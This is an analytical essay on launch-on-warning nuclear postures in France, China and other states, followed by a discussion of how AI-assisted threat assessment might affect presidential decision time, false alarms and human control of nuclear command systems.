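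French planners had less reason than the Americans to launch quickly. The 1972 defence white paper set the goal of being able to inflict unacceptable damage without matching the superpowers' arsenals, which did not require hitting hundreds of Soviet bases before their weapons were launched. When the missile silos entered service, the air force relaxed the bombers' alert from fifteen minutes to six hours.

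France retired the Albion missiles in 1996. Its roughly 290 warheads are now for submarines and aircraft, according to *French nuclear weapons* (2025).

### China's new sensors

For decades China stored its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack. Defence24's *Launch on warning: How China is rewriting its nuclear doctrine* (2026) points out that early warning had no role in this plan, because a few extra minutes would have changed nothing.

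The US Defense Department believes this is changing. Its *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes an "early warning counterstrike", in which China, warned of a missile strike, would launch before the first enemy warhead could detonate. The department calls this "similar to" launch on warning, but it meets the definition of launch on warning used here. According to Defence24, the department treated launch on warning as an aspiration in Chinese military writings in 2019, and by 2023 was describing China as putting the idea into practice. The 2025 edition is more guarded, saying that China "probably made progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability in 2024. War on the Rocks notes that much of the information in that edition stops in late 2024 or early 2025.

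China's infrared warning satellites, called Huoyan ("fire eyes"), orbit at about the same height as DSP. The Pentagon says they can "reportedly" detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, but it gives no source for these figures. Ninety seconds is believable, since DSP achieved it in the 1970s. Estimates of the number of satellites range from three to five. With so few, losing one could leave a gap in coverage, and Chinese analysts want more sensors to confirm an attack.

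China also has at least seven large radars at six sites. Chinese reports put their range at about 4,000 kilometres, which a warhead travelling at seven kilometres a second covers in under ten minutes. If an American ICBM takes thirty minutes to arrive, the satellite alert would come with 26 or 27 minutes left, but radar confirmation would come only in the last ten. Soviet leaders, whose radars were also on their own territory, faced nearly the same gap between alert and confirmation.

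Nobody outside China knows how long its missiles need to escape an attack. If they needed the seven minutes that RAND estimated for Minuteman, leaders would have at most three minutes to decide if they waited for radar, or about nineteen if they acted on the satellites alone. Missiles from American submarines in the Pacific would leave less time in either case.

Chinese experts are aware of the risk of false alarms. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* concludes that China would probably look for technical solutions, because political or regulatory safeguards could slow a launch, and that automatic retaliation is unlikely. It also warns that Chinese interest in fusing data from different sensors could weaken dual phenomenology. An officer who receives one combined assessment can no longer compare two independent reports.

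### Silos that may depend on warning

China has about 320 silos in its northern deserts, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them with solid-fuelled missiles "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike. In December 2024 Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. The Pentagon takes this as a sign that they could launch many silo missiles quickly.

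Defence24 reports that in late 2022 the newspaper of the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, began using slogans such as "duty is battle" that equate peacetime duty with a wartime posture. The slogans and the December launches are evidence of high readiness but, like the fast launch times of American and Soviet missiles, they do not show what order the crews expect to receive.

China's Rocket Force may not be ready to launch within minutes. The Pentagon links corruption to malfunctioning lids on missile silos, which would prevent such a quick launch. President Xi Jinping has also removed two Rocket Force commanders.

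Independent researchers mostly agree that China is moving towards launch on warning. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025), a study for a US defence agency, finds that China has all the elements of a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture: warning sensors, missiles on alert, and a command chain that could decide in time. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) judges that China is "likely adopting" such a posture. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security is more cautious, saying that the evidence "suggests" a move towards the necessary sensors and that prompt launch would be a major departure from past policy.

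*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, questions whether the capability is mature. In its model, no more than two or three Chinese ICBMs survive an American first strike, even if China fills all its new silos. The silos would therefore do little to help China retaliate unless it can launch under attack and builds a stronger warning system. One missile submarine is kept at sea, but CSIS thinks China's submarines would probably not survive either. If Chinese planners agree, they cannot yet rely on submarines as Britain does, and they have a strong motive to launch on warning.

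Some Chinese military researchers doubt that China's arsenal would survive an American strike guided by AI, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's summary of a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. These are researchers' fears, and the investigation quotes no official Chinese statement.

The silos might also be meant to make an attacker use more warheads. An attacker who could not tell which silos held missiles would have to aim at all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. President Carter's shelter plan for the MX missile relied on the same idea. This would give China a reason to build many silos even if it never meant to launch early, but it would not explain the satellites.

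### What Beijing has said

China has not announced a launch-on-warning policy. It says in an official paper that it is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response", but the Arms Control Association notes that this falls short of confirming the Pentagon's claim.

China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* finds that Chinese forces and doctrine still appear to follow that promise, although leaders might abandon it if they faced an existential threat. Launching on warning can be consistent with the promise if the attack is real, because the enemy has already fired, but if the alarm is false, China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

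China therefore probably has at least a rudimentary capability to launch on warning. It may well have a planned option too, but the evidence for one is indirect. It is unknown whether China would rely on that option.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Warning available | Share of force in fixed silos | Declared or inferred posture | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | About 28 minutes by satellite, 15 by radar | About half of missiles and bombers | Planned option to launch before impact | Strong: declassified papers |
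| Soviet Union, 1980s | Nearly 30 minutes by satellite, about 10 by radar | Most warheads | Disputed; probably launch after the first explosions | Moderate: a few witnesses |
| Britain, early 1960s to 1969 | 3 to 9 minutes | None | Bombers take off on warning | Strong: official papers |
| Britain since 1969 | Radar, later satellites as well | None | Able to ride out an attack | Moderate: inferred from the submarines |
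| France, 1971–96 | Unclear, probably very little | 18 missiles, alongside bombers and submarines | Retaliation, with its timing unstated | Weak |
| China, mid-2020s | Reportedly 26 minutes by satellite, perhaps 10 by radar | Perhaps a sixth of warheads | Inferred launch on warning; declared no first use | Moderate for capability, weak for policy |

The Chinese share assumes one warhead on each of about 100 loaded missiles, out of a total of about 600 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also gives a total of about 600.

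The United States had a planned option to launch on warning, and China probably did too. Both had long warning times and exposed silos. Britain had warning but no silos, while France had silos but apparently not much warning. This pattern fits the view that sensors make launch on warning possible and vulnerable missiles make it attractive. The Soviet Union comes closest to a counterexample because it had good warning and exposed silos but chose to wait, though its posture is the most disputed of the five.

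Six rows from five countries are too few to establish a rule. Britain and France could hope that the United States would retaliate if they could not, which made waiting less dangerous for them. China's planners have had decades to study the American case, so China is not independent of it either.

Warning time may also affect which weapons a government buys. A country with four minutes' warning has a strong reason to put its missiles to sea, while one with thirty can keep them in silos and hope to launch in time. Tregenza does not show that this was why Britain bought Polaris. If it was part of the reason, short warning partly explains why Britain had neither silos nor a launch-on-warning option, and the British case is weaker evidence of what a country would do with more warning.

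The order of events in China looks more like absorption than the order in the United States does. China began building its large radars in 2009 and had at least one warning satellite by 2019, before the Pentagon reported that China had loaded missiles into its new silos. The United States had filled its silos before the first DSP warning satellite flew. But Beijing may have planned the sensors and the silos together, and the records that would show this are closed.

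## What does the precedent imply for automated threat assessment?

American commanders want AI to speed up the work between detecting an attack and responding to it. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that US Strategic Command, which he led, would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also said modernising nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that connects sensors, leaders and weapons, would "expand Presidential decision space".

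Major General Ty Neuman, a planner at the Air Force command that runs the bombers and ICBMs, told a conference the same year that speed was "probably the most critical thing", according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He also wanted software to pick the fastest secure route for sending the president's orders to the forces.

Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made the fullest case that AI would give a president more time. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), she argued that an ICBM attack allows 25 to 30 minutes, which nobody can do much to extend. The president would have more of those minutes to decide if computers worked out faster what the sensors had seen and where the missiles were going. She would allow AI almost everywhere in the system but would not give it the authority to release weapons.

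Automation could replace some slow manual work. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes military operations centres where staff still enter information by hand or pass it on over secure telephones. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from several sensors, which would confirm threats sooner and produce fewer false alarms.

### What the critics expect

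The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop of thirty officials and specialists. Some liked the idea of lengthening the decision window. Others feared "unintended decision time compression", in which quick analysis encourages quick decisions and speeds up the whole conflict.

Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, predicts that warfare with AI will leave less time for human judgement and that commanders may have to choose from lists of responses an algorithm has generated.

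Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro, agreed that gaining time for leaders was an "admirable goal". But he thought a president who did not know whether to trust the algorithm would have one more uncertain report to weigh. He was equally worried that people would trust the algorithm too much. In 2003 the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although human operators were nominally in control.

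Specialists disagree about whether AI is already in the warning system. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put it directly into NC3. Mineiro had said in January that American systems for warning and attack assessment already used it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists includes "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people, and reports that the United States uses it to combine early-warning data. By that definition, NORAD's 1979 computers would probably count as AI.

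Saltini and colleagues think that newer kinds of AI will very likely be adopted, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the government's nuclear laboratories. This is weak evidence about missile warning, because the laboratories look after warheads and do not run the warning system.

### Who decides, and how long they have

None of these people wants a machine to order a launch. Cotton promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing such a decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

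Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means in practice. It also does not protect a leader's decision time. The 1979 launch-under-attack option also left the decision to the president, and the objection was that he would have only minutes to make it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, workshop participants knew of no American guidance for judging whether AI is a better way to gain time than changing doctrine.

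### Where the comparison with the 1970s holds

Staff procedures could use up the time software saves, just as they could use up the time satellites gained. Neuman said that AI is only as good as the data it receives and that nobody could tell from the output if the data were corrupted, so he wanted a person to check the information. If officers need two minutes to check an answer the computer produced in two seconds, the president may gain very little time. The check would still be worthwhile if it could catch a mistake.

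Software could also give the president more to consider. In a 2024 talk quoted by TWZ, Cotton said he would like to answer a president's request with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. His example was about planning, when there may be no missile in the air and there are hours to save. But during an attack, a longer list of options could take longer to explain, though this is an inference and a well-designed system might produce a shorter list.

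The closest parallel is the argument about "unambiguous" warning. Around 1970, Perez and Brown could argue for being able to launch early because they expected the new sensors to leave little doubt. If AI produces fewer false alarms, as Saltini and colleagues expect, the most familiar objection to launching on warning weakens again. The reasoning would be the same, but nobody has tested whether officials would respond to better software as they did to better satellites.

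Shanahan worries that AI will create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive. Leaders could easily trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, because years of peacetime operation can show that it rarely gives false alarms but not that it would interpret a real attack correctly. Scharre asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" He said in January 2025 that AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty. They have become more capable since then, so that general claim may become outdated, but this progress has not produced any records of a nuclear attack to test them on.

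Scharre's favourite example is Stanislav Petrov, who used his knowledge of the wider situation to dismiss the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Scharre doubts that an AI system would have understood this context. If Podvig is right, though, less depended on Petrov than Scharre supposes.

AI could also make early launch more attractive by threatening the forces that would otherwise survive an attack. Shanahan regards using AI to find mobile missile launchers and submarines as especially destabilising. The Federation of American Scientists imagines China combining underwater drones with AI models of ocean temperature and sound to track American submarines. Nobody has shown that this would work. But a government that expected to lose its submarines would have a motive to launch early, similar to the one vulnerable silos created in the 1970s, when they accounted for most of the demand for early launch.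 If the Cold War is a guide, AI that finds weapons could do more to encourage launch on warning than AI that interprets warning data.

### Where it breaks down

Satellites detected launches about thirteen minutes earlier than ground radar, which can't see a warhead until it rises above the horizon. Assessment software can't report a launch until a sensor has detected it, so it can save only some of the time people now spend after detection. In the Cold War false alarms whose lengths are known, officers took five to eight minutes to reach a judgement. If those times are typical, even instant assessment would save no more than that.

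Strategic warning is an exception because it does not depend on missile flight time. AI that detected preparations for an attack might give hours or days of warning. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Higgins (2025) suggests that AI could help predict the use of nuclear forces.

Evidence that someone is preparing to launch is much easier to misread than a rocket's exhaust. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a screen that might display the same observation as "missile fueling identified" in a green box or "missile launch preparation detected" in a flashing red one. A leader who believed the red message might be tempted to strike first, and the history of the DSP satellites offers little guidance on that danger.

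In 1970 the United States had no documented launch-on-warning option, and confidence in the sensors helped officials accept one. It now has the option, so AI can't cause the country to adopt it, but AI could make officers more willing to recommend it or planners more willing to depend on it. Higgins says the United States has a launch-on-warning *policy*, but the official position since 2022 is that the country can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so. China is a closer match for the 1970s because it still seems to be building its posture.

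Software also threatens the independence of the two kinds of sensor. With independent errors, Lynn's figures gave about 0.0026 false confirmations a year. Now suppose that a single program interprets both sensors and has a fault that makes it report a confirmed attack once in fifty years. That rate is invented, but it gives

**0.0026 + 0.02 = 0.0226 false confirmations a year**

or about one in 44 years instead of one in four centuries. Nearly all the risk now comes from the program. A third sensor would hardly reduce it if the same program interpreted that one too.

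NORAD's computers already had shared faults in 1979 and 1980. Officers caught them because they could also see data straight from the sensors. They could catch AI errors the same way if the military kept those direct feeds and trained people to read them. Workshop participants feared that such skills would fade as people came to rely on machines. Shanahan adds that an error in one system could spread to connected systems, including ordinary intelligence systems, and that leaders might not know AI had shaped what they were told.

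Higgins proposes using several algorithms trained on different data, and wants the warning system to be able to work without any of them. Different training data would help if one set was bad. It might help less against an unusual attack. There are no real attacks to learn from, so all the algorithms would probably have to train on simulations that rest on similar assumptions.

AI errors may also be harder to recognise and repair. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced implausible numbers, and NORAD could reproduce the fault. A model trained on simulated attacks might make errors that resemble a real attack, although this is speculation. Scharre pointed out that designers often can't work out why a neural network went wrong.

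### Who gets two minutes?

Suppose the Soviet-era timetable still applies and only ICBMs are coming. They take thirty minutes to arrive, a satellite reports them at minute two, and radar reports them at minute fifteen. The defender's own missiles need seven minutes from the president's decision to reach safety, so the president must decide by minute twenty-three. Suppose also, using invented figures, that officers take six minutes to assess the satellite's report and four to assess the radar's.

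A president who waits for radar confirmation gets it at minute nineteen and has four minutes to decide. If software lets officers finish assessing the satellite's report at minute six instead of minute eight, this president gains no time, because the radar confirmation still arrives at minute nineteen. A president willing to decide on the satellite's report alone would have seventeen minutes instead of fifteen. Faster software can therefore increase the incentive to decide without waiting for the radar.

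If the software instead cuts two minutes from the assessment of the *radar* report, confirmation is ready at minute seventeen. What happens next depends on rules that people made before the attack.

| Where the two minutes go | Assessment ready | President receives it | Latest decision | President's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | Minute 19 | Minute 19 | Minute 23 | 4 minutes |
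| To the president | Minute 17 | Minute 17 | Minute 23 | 6 minutes |
| To a further check | Minute 17 | Minute 19 | Minute 23 | 4 minutes |
| To an earlier launch | Minute 17 | Minute 17 | Minute 21 | 4 minutes |

The rules for conference calls determine whether the two minutes the computer saves go to the president or to a further check. If the duty officer has to pass on the computer's assessment immediately, the president has two more minutes to decide. If officers first have to compare it with the original sensor data, the check takes up those two minutes, and the president receives a more reliable assessment at the same time as he would have received one without the computer.

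Whether the missiles leave earlier depends on the war plan. Planners might move the deadline to minute twenty-one because they fear a submarine missile will arrive first, or because they want to hit enemy bases before the weapons there are gone. The president would then have as little time as before. Strategic Air Command had both motives in the 1960s.

A president might also not use the two minutes. The rules might allow a decision as late as minute twenty-three, but a president facing a high-confidence computer assessment and a room full of officers might decide at minute nineteen. The workshop participants feared this compression. The timetable would not show it, because on paper the window would have grown.

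The same choices arise if software speeds up the order instead of the assessment. Neuman's routing system might get a message to the missile crews a minute faster. Planners could use that minute to give the president until minute twenty-four to decide, or they could keep the existing deadline and launch the missiles a minute sooner.

The two minutes saved by the software would not be enough against submarines close to the coast. If the first warhead could reach the missile fields twelve minutes after launch, officers would have to decide by minute five. They would finish assessing the satellite's report at minute eight without the software and at minute six with it.

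### Gaining time in other ways

The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with changes to doctrine, reorganisation and simpler technical upgrades before installing it. Ordinary software and better conference lines could probably save some of the time now lost to manual typing and telephone calls. That time would be worth as much as time saved with AI, and engineers could test the equipment more thoroughly than they could test AI. Conventional upgrades can still go wrong, as the NORAD computers did, and the Federation says that NC3 has more than two hundred separate programmes to work through.

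Dropping the prompt-launch option would gain far more time. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for a prompt nuclear counterattack. In the two-minute example, a president who did not have to launch before impact would no longer face a deadline at minute twenty-three. He could wait to see whether anything exploded, and might then have hours or days to decide.

Cotton's statement contains the main objection, although he was not answering Kimball. He told the senators that the Minutemen discourage an attack because no enemy can be confident of destroying them "prior to launch". If the United States announced that it would never launch them early, an enemy could be more confident of success. The United States would also have to accept that it would probably lose many of the missiles in their silos. Any president who waited would depend on communications that an attacker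 would try to destroy.

The objection is weaker than it looks. The United States could give a president more time by removing launch on warning from its war plan, and still deter an enemy by keeping missiles that can launch quickly, because the enemy could not safely assume that they would stay in their silos. But the change would do little to reassure other countries, and officers might bring the option back in a crisis. Garwin's critics were right to doubt that a government can keep a capability like this entirely in reserve. Even so, restoring the option would take deliberate effort, while using one already in the plan requires only an order.

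**Relying on forces that can survive an attack** makes it easier to wait. Cotton said the fourteen Ohio-class submarines represent 70 percent of the United States' day-to-day nuclear capabilities and patrol the oceans "virtually undetected". With those submarines, the United States could lose its silos and still retaliate on a large scale. This is a stronger position than the Pentagon had in 1980, when officials did not want so much of the arsenal at sea.

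The objections are practical. The Navy has extended the submarines' service lives to 42 years, and they will start to retire in 2027 at about one a year. Cotton warned of an unacceptable gap if their replacement does not make its first patrol by 2031. AI might also help an enemy find submarines, and if they became easy to find, a president who had given up early launch would be worse off than one who had kept it. For now, that possibility is a reason to watch the technology and keep other forces that can survive, but a poor reason to leave a president with four minutes today.

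**Protecting the command system** is the least controversial choice. A president can safely wait only if orders will still get through afterwards. Cotton asked Congress to pay for new airborne command posts and new aircraft to relay orders, but they will take years to arrive. Saltini and colleagues point out that many NC3 systems serve conventional forces too, so an enemy might attack them in a conventional war and seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

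Governments could also agree on limits. Kimball suggests a binding commitment to human control and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop AI systems from taking steps that lead towards nuclear escalation. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that countries may have no way of checking whether humans control one another's weapons. A promise not to launch on warning would be just as hard to check. A government that gave up launch on warning would still gain decision time, because its leader could wait whether or not its rivals believed the promise.
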